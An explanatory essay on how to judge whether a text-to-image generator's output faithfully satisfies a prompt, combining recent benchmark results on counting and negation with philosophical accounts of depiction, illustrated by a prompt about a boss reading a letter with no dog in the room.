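# What it means for a generated image to faithfully satisfy an instruction

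## What a prompt asks for and what an image settles

A text-to-image generator is a computer system that produces a picture from a written prompt. Within a few years, such systems went from research demonstrations to everyday tools. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with that company's image models alone. A prompt is usually an instruction to show a certain scene, so it makes sense to ask whether the resulting image shows it.

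A sentence can leave out nearly everything about how a scene looks, but a picture can leave out much less. "A woman eating breakfast" is a perfectly good description, but anything resembling a photograph of her has to show a particular hairstyle and particular food from a particular viewpoint. Every such image therefore contains a good deal that nobody requested. Judging whether it satisfies the request requires telling the harmless additions from the ones that defeat the request. It also raises the more basic question of what makes a marked surface a picture of a woman eating breakfast at all. Philosophers use the term "depiction" for the way pictures, as opposed to words, represent things.

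### From text to image

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) briefly describes the outline that most current generators share. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of numerical codes. A second network then uses those codes to build an image, typically in a compressed form that the system expands into pixels at the end. In many systems this second network is a diffusion model. Its developers add noise to training pictures step by step and train the network to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts from random noise and removes it in stages, with the text codes guiding each stage. Other systems are autoregressive, meaning they predict the picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word.

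The parts have grown more capable. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose encoder is a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and can answer questions about an image) and whose generating network processes pieces of text and pieces of image together in one sequence.

The same prompt gives a different picture on each run because the starting noise is random. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of how generators handle complex prompts, represents this as a probability distribution *p*(*x* | *y*), where *y* is the prompt and *x* an image. For the prompt "a woman eating breakfast", a system can produce many different pictures, some much more likely than others.

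The image model may also never receive the user's own words. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that a language model "will automatically revise your prompt" before the image model starts, and that developers can read the revised text afterwards. This prompt rewriting can add details, resolve ambiguities or change the emphasis.

None of this machinery contains a rule such as "exactly four". Abdoli and colleagues stress that a count, a line of lettering or a spatial arrangement has to emerge from a learned, continuous mapping between text codes and pixels. They think this is why such requests remain comparatively hard for every system they tested.

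### How well current systems carry out explicit requests

The leading systems now handle simple requests very well. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, checks whether images contain a few named objects with the right counts, colors and positions. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls basic prompt following largely saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for ordinary tests to distinguish them.

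Harder prompts do reveal differences between the systems. Abdoli and colleagues at the company Perle started with about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs, picked the 48 that a language model rated most difficult, and gave them to four commercial systems. One language model wrote a weighted list of requirements for each image, and a different one checked the image against the list. Out of 100, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 scored 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 scored 65.7, and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 63.3.

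Hu and colleagues give the same Google model, under its other name of Nano Banana Pro, only 23.9 out of 100. The two results are compatible because the paper's 801 prompts lie, by design, at the limit of what systems can do. Examples include 23 dice that add up to 131, and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Under the paper's strict marking, an image that misses a single hard requirement scores zero (with partial credit the model reaches 40.0). OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that wrote program code to draw each picture, beat all the dedicated image models with 40.5. When another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0. The gain was largest on prompts that call for a calculation, from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model did the calculation and gave the image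 model an explicit description. Hu and colleagues warn that their scores do not represent performance on easy prompts.

Image generators handle requests to leave something out much worse than requests to put something in. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. Given a prompt stating that there is not an ambulance on a rural road, three models with publicly released weights (FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5) all drew the ambulance. Given a prompt stating that a tiger is absent from a jungle clearing, two of the three left it out. Human raters who looked at images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 found the negated concept in 87.3% of those made from negated prompts. That figure covers negated properties and relations, such as an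 "unlit" lamp, as well as absent objects, so it is not the rate at which the models draw an object that the prompt excludes.

Two closed systems, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, responded to the negation more than three times as strongly as the open models on identical prompts, but still scored only about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score is low partly because the automatic measure undercounts clean removals. In a representative sample from the open models, it detected a clean removal in 0.5% of cases, while human raters saw one in 6.2%.

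Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness by a different method in *NegT2IBench*. They compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to appear in both cases so that a model could not succeed by leaving it out. Across eleven open models, images satisfied the positive color prompts 85.0% of the time and the negated ones 31.3% of the time. For nearness ("not far from the parking meter"), the two figures were almost equal, at 45.8% and 43.2%. In 41.5% of the cases where an image failed an individual requirement, it showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. If anything, the pass rates overstate how well the models handle negation, since a model that ignores the word "not" will sometimes pass by luck.

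Vatsa and colleagues attribute the trouble with negation partly to training data, because people who caption pictures rarely mention what is missing. Neither of the two negation studies covers GPT-Image-2 or 2.5, so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

### What a prompt leaves open

A system that carried out every explicit request would still have a great deal to decide. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open details that the image has to settle. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) classifies the ways this happens.

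A prompt can have more than one reading. In "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", the grammar allows the cat, the mouse or both to be on the skateboard. In "the man picked up the bat", the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The pronoun in "a book on a chair and a toy beside it" could refer to the book or the chair. The number of objects can also be unclear, as in "three people holding a large book", which could describe one shared book or three books.

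In other cases the wording is clear but incomplete. A prompt about a ball on a rug can omit the rug's texture and the direction of the light, and few people who ask for a picture of a man specify that he should be wearing clothes. Hutchinson and colleagues call these details unmarked defaults and note that the list of them is potentially endless. Vague words also leave details open, since "tall" means different things in different countries. Other missing details depend on place. A picture of "a man counting money in a car" must put the steering wheel on one side or the other and make the banknotes look like some currency.

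A prompt can also imply objects without naming them. "A monkey cutting a cake" calls for a knife or some other cutting instrument, and "a wedding" seems to need at least two people. These objects differ from the texture of the rug, which can be anything, because a monkey with empty paws is arguably not cutting the cake.

The last group concerns the picture more than the scene. The user may not have chosen between a photograph, a cartoon and a woodcut, or between a view from the floor and one from the ceiling. Viewpoint can also affect whether the image matches the prompt. In "a house with a tree to the left of it", "left" could mean the viewer's left or the left of someone looking out from the house's front door. Hutchinson and colleagues also mention "a painting of a horse", which could mean a horse in a painterly style or a scene that contains a painting of a horse.

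Ambiguity and omission in a prompt affect an image's accuracy differently. Someone who types "bat" nearly always means either the animal or the club, and a picture of the other is a mistake even though the word can mean both. If a prompt leaves out the texture of a rug, the user has probably not thought about it, so there is no intended texture for the system to get wrong. Choosing such a detail is called filling in. A violation, by contrast, omits something that the instruction requires or shows something that it excludes.

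### Depicted, good, true, wanted

Pictorial content is what a picture shows, meaning the things in its scene and their properties and relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) distinguishes this from whom or what the picture refers to. Kramskoy's 1873 portrait and Repin's 1901 portrait both refer to Tolstoy, but their content differs, since the first shows a dark-haired man seated in a black smock and the second a gray-haired man standing in a white one. Many pictures have no sitter, such as a genre picture that shows a peasant or a horse but no particular one, and most prompts are for pictures of this kind.

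How well an image matches its prompt is also separate from how good a picture it is. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra matched the prompts far better than GPT-Image-2.5 did but made plainer pictures, with an aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51. A faithful image doesn't have to be true to life either. It can show a mountain of gold, although no such mountain exists, and one prompt in *GenOlympiad* calls for a football team celebrating because it came last. Changing that scene to something more believable would make the image less faithful to the prompt.

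A faithful image does not have to please the user either. A user can receive exactly the scene they described, dislike it and change the prompt, or receive something else and keep it. Li and colleagues grade image generators separately on technical quality, aesthetics, alignment with the text, fidelity to the real world and creativity. Faithfulness to an instruction is closest to their score for alignment, though one cannot tell from a score what alignment consists of.

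### A boss, a letter and no dog

A single prompt can carry most of these difficulties:

> A boss reads a letter at a desk; there is no dog in the room.

The evidence about negation suggests that a generator might well put a dog on the carpet. Everyone would call that a failure, so we learn little from it. Four other hypothetical images are harder to judge.

1. The plain image shows a boss at a desk reading a letter, with no dog anywhere. The boss is a woman of about fifty in a gray suit. The prompt does not mention sex, age or clothes, but a realistic picture of a boss has to settle them somehow.
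2. The framed-dog image is the same except for a photograph of a spaniel on the wall. There is a picture of a dog in the room, and a dog is visible to anyone who looks at the image, yet no dog is in the room with the boss.
3. The turned-letter image has the boss, the desk and the letter, but the written side of the letter faces the camera. Viewers can read it and the boss cannot. Every object is present and the action that connects them is doubtful.
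4. The written-prompt image is a white sheet bearing the words "A boss reads a letter at a desk; there is no dog in the room", and nothing else. It conveys the requested scene completely, in words, and depicts only some lettering.

There are four main accounts of when an image like these satisfies the user's request. The first is that the prompt, read as a description, must be true of the scene the image shows. The second is that suitable viewers must be able to see the requested scene in the image. The third is that it depends on the intention of the user who wrote the prompt, or of whoever made the picture or the system behind it. The fourth is that shared expectations in the practice of ordering pictures determine what an image must contain and what its maker is free to choose.

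## The view that the image must make the description true

A simple way to check a generated image is to work out what scene it shows and then ask whether the prompt is true of that scene. On the view that faithfulness is a matter of truth, this check is sufficient.

The view easily accommodates details that nobody requested. An image of a woman in a gray suit eating toast by a window at eight in the morning satisfies "a woman eating breakfast" because it makes that description true. If she is washing the dishes instead, the image fails, however good it looks. Judging the image this way doesn't require finding out what the user had in mind.

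All this assumes that only some scenes fit a given picture. The philosopher Gabriel Greenberg has worked out in some detail what this fit consists of.

### How a scene fits a picture

Greenberg (2021), in *Semantics of Pictorial Space*, starts from geometrical projection, a family of methods for mapping a three-dimensional space onto a flat surface. Renaissance perspective is the best known. Straight lines run to a chosen point in a real or imaginary world from everything around it. A flat plane crosses these lines, so that each line links some part of the world to a spot on the plane. A further rule determines what mark goes on each spot. In a simple line drawing, a spot is black if its line leads to an unobstructed edge and white if it leads to an unobstructed surface. The point and the plane together make up a viewpoint, and Greenberg calls a world paired with a viewpoint a scene.

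Greenberg uses projection, the method artists use to get from a scene to a picture, to interpret a picture that already exists. A picture is accurate of a scene from a given viewpoint only if projecting the scene from that viewpoint yields the picture. An engraving of the buildings of Timbuktu can't be an accurate picture of an empty room or a herd of elk, because neither would project to those marks.

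The method of projection varies with what Greenberg calls the system of depiction, roughly the pictorial counterpart of a language. In perspective, converging lines on the page can stand for the parallel edges of a cube. In the parallel projection that engineers use, the same lines can only stand for edges that really converge, so the same drawing may show a cube in one system and an irregular solid in the other. Similarly, a white area in a black-and-white line drawing leaves the color of a thing open, but in a color drawing it shows that the thing is white.

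A picture can be accurate in this sense without being realistic. It may contain very little information, provided that none of it is wrong. Greenberg (2013), in *Beyond Resemblance*, gives the example of a black-and-white sketch of Barack Obama, which can be perfectly accurate even though it does not specify any colors. Its wobbly pen lines do not depict his face as wobbly.

In that earlier article Greenberg treated projection as both necessary and sufficient for accuracy. He later gave up the sufficiency claim because a drawing of a cube is also a projection of countless lopsided solids that happen to line up from the right spot. If the drawing fit all of them, it would not show a cube. Geometry alone fixes only a "skeletal" content, meaning which edges, surfaces or colors lie in which direction. Depth, solid shape and properties such as being a person belong to a fuller content, which Greenberg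 thinks perception, the maker's intentions and ordinary reasoning about communication all help to supply. A photograph-like image of a boss is, geometrically, just as good a projection of a painted cardboard cutout, so projection alone is not enough to say that the image shows a boss.

### What a picture is of, and what it answers to

To call a picture inaccurate, one also has to know which scene it was supposed to fit. Greenberg imagines attending a staff meeting with Obama and drawing it accurately from memory the next day. A week later he draws the same moment again, but misremembers and gives Obama long, spiky hair. Both drawings are of Obama at that meeting, but only the first is accurate.

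Greenberg's three-part model helps identify what the two drawings share. A picture's singular content is the individuals it depicts, in this case Obama and the others in the room. Its attributive content is the properties and relations it gives them, including the hair. The accuracy target is the scene the picture is judged against, here the meeting at that moment from that seat. A picture is accurate when those individuals have those properties and relations in the target. The target has to be separate from the content. Otherwise the spiky-haired drawing would be accurate too, because it matches the scene it shows.

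Most generated images do not depict a particular real scene. They are more like another of Greenberg's cases, the drawing an architect makes when a client asks how a house would look after some alterations. The conversation leaves open a range of possible scenes, and Greenberg counts the drawing as accurate if it fits at least one of them. The architect may draw the sun coming from the left although nobody mentioned the sun. On the truth view, a prompt similarly picks out all the scenes in which its description is true. The user of an image generator usually wants a picture, not a report on anything, but this is not a problem for the view. As Greenberg notes, even a picture that serves as an instruction has accuracy conditions, although its purpose is not to be accurate.

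### The condition written out

Let *x* be the image and *y* the prompt. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of scenes compatible with everything the image shows, and *D*(*y*) the set of scenes in which the prompt's description is true. The truth view then comes to this:

*C*(*x*) ⊆ *D*(*y*)

The description must be true in every scene compatible with the picture. A scene here is a world paired with a viewpoint, because phrases like "to the left of the house" can be true from one side and false from the other.

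The architect's rule was weaker, requiring only that the two sets overlap, so that some scene fits both the picture and the words. That is too lenient for a prompt. A picture of a closed office door is compatible with a boss reading a letter behind it, but nobody who asked for the boss would accept it. Consistent with the stronger rule, Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a system asked for "eight tall buildings" should choose an arrangement and a perspective that let a viewer verify the count from the image alone. If one tower might be standing behind another, some scenes compatible with the picture have eight towers and others have seven or nine, so the picture's set overlaps the description's set but does not lie inside it.

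The formula has an awkward consequence for impossible pictures. Robert Hopkins observes in *Explaining Depiction* that pictures can show inconsistent states of affairs, as some of M. C. Escher's drawings do. No possible scene fits such a picture, so *C*(*x*) is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. A picture of an endless staircase would therefore satisfy every prompt, however unrelated. Requiring *C*(*x*) to contain at least one scene fixes this, but then no picture can satisfy a prompt for an endless staircase. A defender could instead admit impossible scenes alongside the possible ones, which seems right, though it makes the theory of scenes much less tidy.

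Some philosophers would object to comparing the two sets, because they think pictures and sentences have different kinds of content. Their main argument is that pictures have no equivalent of the word "not". Alex Grzankowski's *Pictures Have Propositional Content* defends the comparison by arguing that a picture expresses a proposition, the same kind of thing that a sentence or a belief expresses. Grzankowski is inclined to model this proposition as a set of possible worlds. It will usually be very rich, and Grzankowski suggests that it might be a long conjunction, with the picture more or less accurate depending on how many of the conjuncts are true. The truth view could use the same idea to give partial credit to an image that meets four of a prompt's five requirements.

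Text-to-image models rest on the premise that text and image are interchangeable. In *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, the art historian Wasielewski (2025) questions whether the shared numerical form that makes this possible removes the differences between them. The truth view is compatible with such differences, because it only requires that the text and the image each rule some scenes in and others out, without translating either into the other.

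### All and only

Hutchinson and colleagues also consider a much stricter standard. Other things being equal, they suggest, an image is better if it is consistent with "all and only the same world fragments" as the text. In the notation above, that is:

*C*(*x*) = *D*(*y*)

The "only" half is the truth view's condition. The "all" half adds that the picture must not exclude anything the text permits. If the prompt is "a woman eating breakfast", a picture of a woman eating toast fails this added condition, because the prompt also permits porridge. Under the resulting policy, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the image should leave open whatever the prompt leaves open.

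In 1710 the philosopher George Berkeley argued against the notion of a general idea of a triangle, one that is neither equilateral, isosceles, nor scalene. He could not form such an idea and doubted that anyone could. He was writing about ideas in the mind, but his point seems at least as strong for triangles on paper. Hopkins similarly claims in *Explaining Depiction* that a picture cannot show something as simply triangular or as simply a table. It shows, for example, an isosceles triangle, or a table with three legs and a square top. Hopkins adds that a picture's content is never completely determinate, since no picture fixes the shape of a table in every detail.

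Berkeley answered the worry about geometry by pointing out that a teacher can draw one particular triangle and use it to stand for all triangles. Greenberg similarly distinguishes what a picture shows from what someone uses it to convey. If a friend asks what you had for breakfast and you send a detailed drawing, your message may be only that you had toast with butter and jam, though the drawing also shows the shape of the toast and the position of the crumbs. A user who wants an image for a slide about breakfasts in general may be happy to use a picture of one particular breakfast in this way. But this use doesn't make the picture's content more general, so it doesn't help to meet the "all and only" standard.

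### The tiger's stripes

The modern debate about how much a picture has to specify grew out of a dispute over mental images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* lists Daniel Dennett among the critics of the theory that mental images are pictures in the head. His example was a striped tiger, which people can imagine without imagining any particular number of stripes. The argument is that a picture would have to show a definite number, so what people have in their heads is more like a description.

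Ned Block replied that this kind of argument commits a "photographic fallacy", because it assumes that every picture must be as definite as a photograph. Many pictures are less definite than that. Lacey, in *iff illocutions*, reports the defenders' favorite example, the stick figure, which can leave open whether a person is male or female, clothed or unclothed. The drawing doesn't specify the detail at all, so the detail is "not merely blurred or hidden".

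Dominic Lopes uses this contrast in *Understanding Pictures* (1996). Sometimes a picture leaves a feature open because of something else it shows, as when a man's hat hides whether he is bald. At other times nothing else in the picture hides the feature, and the picture is simply non-committal, as when a line drawing leaves the color of a coat open.

*How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?* (Fink, 2019) gives an example of a picture that leaves a detail open because part of its subject is hidden. A picture of Tony the Tiger, the cartoon mascot, has exactly 13 visible stripes. Yet it does not settle how many stripes Tony has, because his lower half and the back of his head are out of view, and two of the visible stripes might join up behind him. Likewise, each pixel of a generated image has an exact color, but it doesn't follow that the scene it shows is exact in every respect.

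Block's side therefore seems right that pictures can leave a great deal open, including things that a photograph would normally reveal, but there are some things they cannot leave open. The sentence "two people are sitting down" implies no particular posture, whereas according to Greenberg, a picture of two people sitting down always gives them some posture, at some angle to the viewpoint, even if only roughly. This makes the "all" half of the strict standard impossible to meet for nearly every prompt. For example, "A boss reads a letter at a desk" allows the boss to lean forward or back, and any picture of the boss will exclude some postures that the sentence allows.

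### Blur, stick figures and turned backs

An image could still come closer to the standard without reaching it. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest three techniques. A system can blur the background, so that objects the prompt does not mention stay vague. It can draw stick figures, which show fewer of the physical features that people associate with particular social groups. It can also turn a figure away from the viewer, which reduces the need to invent a face.

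Each of these can leave out some details but not others. A view from behind hides a person's face but still shows hair, build and clothes. Blurring a book on a shelf hides its title but leaves a dark rectangle about the size of a book. The stick figure leaves out the most, since it can omit sex, age and clothing at once, but its arms and legs still point in definite directions.

A more serious difficulty is that the two halves of "all and only" can conflict. Making a picture less definite enlarges the set of scenes compatible with it, which helps to include every scene that fits the prompt but risks including scenes that do not. Suppose a system turns the boss's back to the viewer to leave the face unspecified. The boss's body may then hide the letter, so the image no longer shows that anyone is reading. Blurring the picture until the boss's sex is uncertain leaves an optional detail open,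 but it may also reduce the letter, which the prompt requires, to a pale patch that could just as well be a napkin.

Some ambiguities have no visual counterpart. Only a very peculiar picture could leave open whether a man is holding an animal or a baseball bat. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that conveying a prompt's ambiguity in a picture is often extremely hard or impossible, and they think that producing a varied set of images will usually be more practical. They propose "all and only" for ranking images when other things are equal, though other things are seldom equal. If someone asks for a picture of a boss, a stick figure comes closer to the generality of the request, but most people would still prefer the woman in the gray suit. The strict standard is therefore a poor test of whether an image satisfies a prompt. The one-way condition is more plausible because it allows the image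 to include details the prompt doesn't specify.

### Names and styles

Proper names pose a problem for the one-way condition. The description "Churchill sits at a desk" is true only in scenes that contain Churchill himself. But a picture of Churchill may look exactly like a picture of his wax double, as Grzankowski notes, so the marks on the surface cannot guarantee that Churchill is there. The three-part model can handle this case, because if Churchill belongs to the singular content of the image, every compatible scene contains him. This leaves open what makes him part of the singular content. The answer probably involves causes and intentions.

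Hopkins's *Explaining Depiction* discusses a drawing of St Anne of the kind Leonardo made, in which one sees a woman from the front. Nobody, including Leonardo, knew what Anne looked like. Hopkins prefers to say that the drawing depicts a woman with certain features and represents Anne in some way that is not pictorial. If he is right, what is true in the depicted scene can settle only part of whether an image satisfies a prompt that contains a name. It can settle whether the image shows a woman sitting with a child, for example, but something other than depiction has to make her Anne.

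Words for styles raise a different problem. In a prompt for "a woodcut of a boss at a desk", the word "woodcut" is not true of anything in the office. The best reply is that the word selects a system of depiction and is not part of the description. The image must then belong to that system, and its content, interpreted by the system's rules, must make the rest of the prompt true. The system has to be identified first because it affects the content. For example, a gray area in a black-and-white photograph does not show that the boss's suit is gray. If a prompt is ambiguous, as "a painting of a horse" is, someone must decide what it means before applying the test.

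Cartoons and other stylized pictures are harder to explain on the truth view. On a pedestrian crossing sign, a black disk floats above a thin black body, but viewers don't take the sign to show a sphere hovering over a person with no neck. Greenberg admits that strict projection fails for pictures like this. He proposes that projection still governs the overall layout, while learned methods for drawing people, trees and so on govern the individual figures, and he leaves the details to future work. Without those details, the truth view doesn't settle, for example, whether a cartoon doctor drawn with four fingers on each hand has four fingers in the scene or this is just how cartoonists draw hands.

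### Where the content comes from

The truth view compares what an image shows with what a prompt describes, but so far it has taken for granted what the image shows. Greenberg gives reasons to worry about this in his blog post *Seven Puzzles of Pictorial Content*. He imagines drawing a cube and then the end of a long box, each from directly in front, and producing the same square both times. If the first drawing shows a cube and the second a box, something other than the marks must make the difference. If not, neither picture shows the solid shape of its subject, although both are perfectly accurate.

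Another puzzle is how much a portrait of Lady Gaga shows about her. Most people would say that it shows her as having a nose, and many would say that it shows her as a person. It is less clear that it shows her as having lungs, or as a musician, and it would be strange to say that it shows her as having sung "Telephone". In the discussion below the post, Greenberg explains that if viewers may add anything they know about the subject, the picture will show far too much, but if they may use only what the visual system delivers, a bare square can never show a cube. One commenter replied that familiarity helps determine what a picture shows. A drawing of a deliberately distorted room can be identical to a drawing of an ordinary one, and people see the ordinary room because that is the kind they know.

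A supporter of the truth view can respond in two ways. The first is to count only the content that all identical pictures share. This keeps the test independent of anyone's reactions or purposes, but hardly any image would pass, because the shared content is also compatible with scenes of cardboard cutouts or wax figures. The second is to count the fuller content and accept that viewers, makers or customs help determine it. I think anyone who checks an image against a list of requirements is in effect doing this.

 

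### The boss, the letter and the dog

Of the four images made for the prompt "A boss reads a letter at a desk; there is no dog in the room", the sheet of lettering is the easiest to judge. The scenes that fit this image contain a white surface with black marks but need not contain a boss, so the image fails. It fails only because the test is limited to pictorial content. If the meaning of the words on the sheet also counted, the image would match the prompt perfectly and would even meet the "all and only" standard, which no ordinary picture can meet.

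The image with the framed photograph passes, because "there is no dog in the room" can be true of a room whose walls are covered with photographs of dogs. A checker that only detected dog shapes would wrongly reject the image.

With the turned letter, whether the description is true depends on the side of the paper that the viewer cannot see. The boss could be reading something on the back, but in other scenes compatible with the image, the back is blank and she is only staring at it. Because the description is false in those scenes, the image fails the condition as written.

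The same strictness could also rule out the plain image, where the back of the letter faces the viewer and nothing visible proves that there is writing on the boss's side. A dog could be asleep behind the desk or just outside the frame, since pictures leave open whatever is hidden or out of view. To let the plain image pass, the truth view has to exclude scenes with blank letters and concealed dogs as abnormal. This is reasonable, and it also gives the expected verdict on the turned letter, because people do not normally read a letter from the back. But projection cannot determine what is normal in an office.

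The word "boss" depends even more on things outside the image. Hopkins holds in *Explaining Depiction* that a picture can depict only what can be seen, and authority over other employees is not visible in the way a gray suit is. The woman at the desk might be an assistant sitting in her boss's chair. If the prompt could make her the boss by supplying whatever the picture lacks, it could also supply an unseen boss behind the closed door. A more promising answer is that viewers can see her as a boss, given the suit, the desk and what they know about offices.

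## The view that viewers must see the requested scene in the image

People who look at the woman in the gray suit see a boss reading a letter, without working out which scenes would project to those pixels. This is enough on the view that faithfulness depends on viewers, which holds that an image satisfies a prompt when suitable viewers see in it the scene the prompt describes.

Projection alone could not tell a woman from a cardboard cutout, but viewers of an ordinary picture rarely hesitate between the two.

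### Seeing a scene in a surface

The philosopher Richard Wollheim called the experience "seeing-in". Someone looking at a painting of a bison sees a bison in it while remaining aware of a flat, painted surface. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wollheim took these to be two aspects of a single experience. He called awareness of the marks the configurational aspect, and awareness of one thing standing out in front of, or receding behind, another the recognitional aspect. Wollheim was arguing against the art historian Ernst Gombrich, whom he read as saying that viewers alternate between surface and scene, as they do between the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing.

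Vision science gives Wollheim some support. Marchetti (2025), in *Triangulating Depiction*, explains that a picture presents the eyes with conflicting evidence. Shading, perspective and overlapping objects suggest depth, while the slight difference between the two eyes' views indicates a flat surface. The psychologists Reinhard Niederée and Dieter Heyer propose that the visual system sorts this evidence into two linked representations, one of the surface and one of the scene.

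Wollheim said little about why a particular surface makes people see a bison and not a horse. Robert Hopkins's answer is that to see a bison in a surface is to experience the marks on it as resembling a bison in outline shape. An object's outline shape is the flat shape it has in perspective projection from the viewer's position, so a coin seen at an angle has an elliptical outline shape.

Hopkins allows that a picture's content may differ from what people see in it, because educated viewers discount features they attribute to the style. This helps with the cartoon doctor, whose missing fingers were a problem for the truth view. Viewers see a four-fingered hand in the drawing, but those who know cartoons do not conclude that the doctor has lost a finger.

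Dominic Lopes objects that people may notice the resemblance only after they know what the picture shows, in which case the resemblance cannot explain how they know. He and Flint Schier instead explain depiction by recognition. For Schier, a picture of a dog is something that can trigger the ability people use to recognize dogs. This would explain why people need so little teaching to understand pictures. Someone who can interpret a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can usually interpret a picture of a dog in the same style, whereas knowing the French word for "cat" doesn't help someone understand the French word for "dog". Lopes adds that the skill depends on the style, so a person may be able to interpret photographs but not cubist paintings.

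Critics object that these theories do not explain why a picture of a dog triggers the same recognition ability as a real dog. That is a serious gap in a theory of depiction, but it matters less for judging whether an image satisfies a prompt for a dog, which mainly requires knowing whether people recognize a dog in it.

### Pictures that nobody drew

Seeing a scene in an image does not depend on who arranged the marks. Leonardo advised painters to look for landscapes and battles in the stains on old walls, and people see faces in clouds. They can also see a boss in a generated image, even though no person drew her.

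Most of these philosophers later bring in a maker. In Wollheim's story, seeing a bison in a surface counts as seeing it correctly only once someone has marked the surface so that others will see a bison there. Hopkins defines depiction as requiring someone to produce the experience deliberately. In both theories, the maker's intention provides a standard of correctness, which determines which of the things a viewer could see in a picture is the one it depicts. *Depiction and synthetic images* argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to any such requirement. But someone checking an image against a prompt may not need the maker, because the prompt already specifies what viewers ought to see.

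Lopes's theory fits generated images less neatly because he also holds that pictures transmit information from their subjects, and no actual boss was the source of this image. The theory may fit better when a prompt names a real person. Magnus (2024), in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, notes that a generated image's resemblance to a person named in the prompt does not depend on the user's beliefs, and compares such images with photographs in this respect. A user who asks for a picture of Churchill, wrongly thinking that he was thin, will probably still get a picture of a stout man.

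Briscoe (2016), in *Depiction, Pictorial Experience, and Vision Science*, denies that a picture has to communicate anything. Some pictures, he argues, work like a decoy duck, which makes no statement about ducks but still fails if it looks wrong, because real ducks stay away. A generated image could likewise succeed or fail through the experience it produces, even if nobody is using it to say anything. But Briscoe's decoys have designers who want them to look like ducks, so intention still plays some part in his account.

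Leaving out the maker also makes the view too permissive unless it has further conditions. A photograph of a stained wall does not satisfy a prompt for "a battle" just because a patient user can find a battle in the stains. Schier imagined a blank canvas that gives people the illusion of seeing a portrait of Marilyn Monroe, though the canvas presumably depicts nothing. The view should therefore require that suitable viewers see the scene readily and because of the marks on the surface.

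### Asking people what they see

Researchers apply something like this view whenever they pay people to rate images. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of collecting these ratings. They recruited 40 people, who gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours. The generators they used are now outdated, but the results about rating are still useful.

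On one form, raters answered the question "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" on a scale from 1 to 5. On another, they marked each word of the prompt as aligned with the image or not. On a third, they answered yes/no questions that software had derived from the prompt. On the last, they compared two images side by side and chose the one that matched the prompt better. Raters could also say they were unsure.

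The table shows how much they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each range gives the values across different generators or pairs of generators.

| Form of question | Prompts collected from earlier datasets | Prompts written to test particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Word by word | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
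| Yes/no checklist | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Choice between two images | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the two detailed forms are the most reliable, which is clearest for the skill-testing prompts. On the collected prompts, though, raters using the scale agreed more than those using the checklist for two of the four generators. Raters can also agree on the details of an image, such as a woman, a desk and a letter, but disagree about whether it is what the user asked for.

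The way raters are asked to judge images can change which model scores higher. On the collected prompts, word-by-word marking gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an average of 0.86 out of 1 and Google's Imagen 0.74, while the checklist gave Stable Diffusion 0.76 and Imagen 0.84. For one prompt that ruled out cars, raters marked every word as aligned in all four images, but three of those images got only half marks on the checklist because the software had mishandled the negation and produced a question about whether there were cars.

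The share of "unsure" ratings varies just as much. On the skill-testing prompts, it was 2 to 4% on the scale and 30 to 33% on the checklist. Perhaps doubtful raters using the scale find it easy to pick a 3.

The best way to collect ratings depends on what raters are judging. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six trained raters judge images using different methods, with 30 prompts for each comparison. For lettering, agreement was 0.63 when raters said only whether the text was right, 0.81 when they used a scale, and 0.89 when they checked each word. For visual flaws such as distorted hands, agreement on a scale was only 0.39. When raters painted over the flawed regions, agreement on the size of the flawed area was 0.82, though with so few prompts the plausible range is wide (0.56 to 0.89).

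Human raters in the Gecko study showed rather low agreement when they chose between two images. Vision-language models used in place of human viewers may differ, since Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GenArena* that one such model was more consistent when it compared images than when it scored them one at a time.

Some rating instructions do not isolate faithfulness. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) has raters give a single score from 1 to 5 that combines the match with the prompt, the beauty of the image and its technical quality, so a 3 may mean that something is missing or only that the hands look odd. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) avoids this problem by asking about seven aspects separately.

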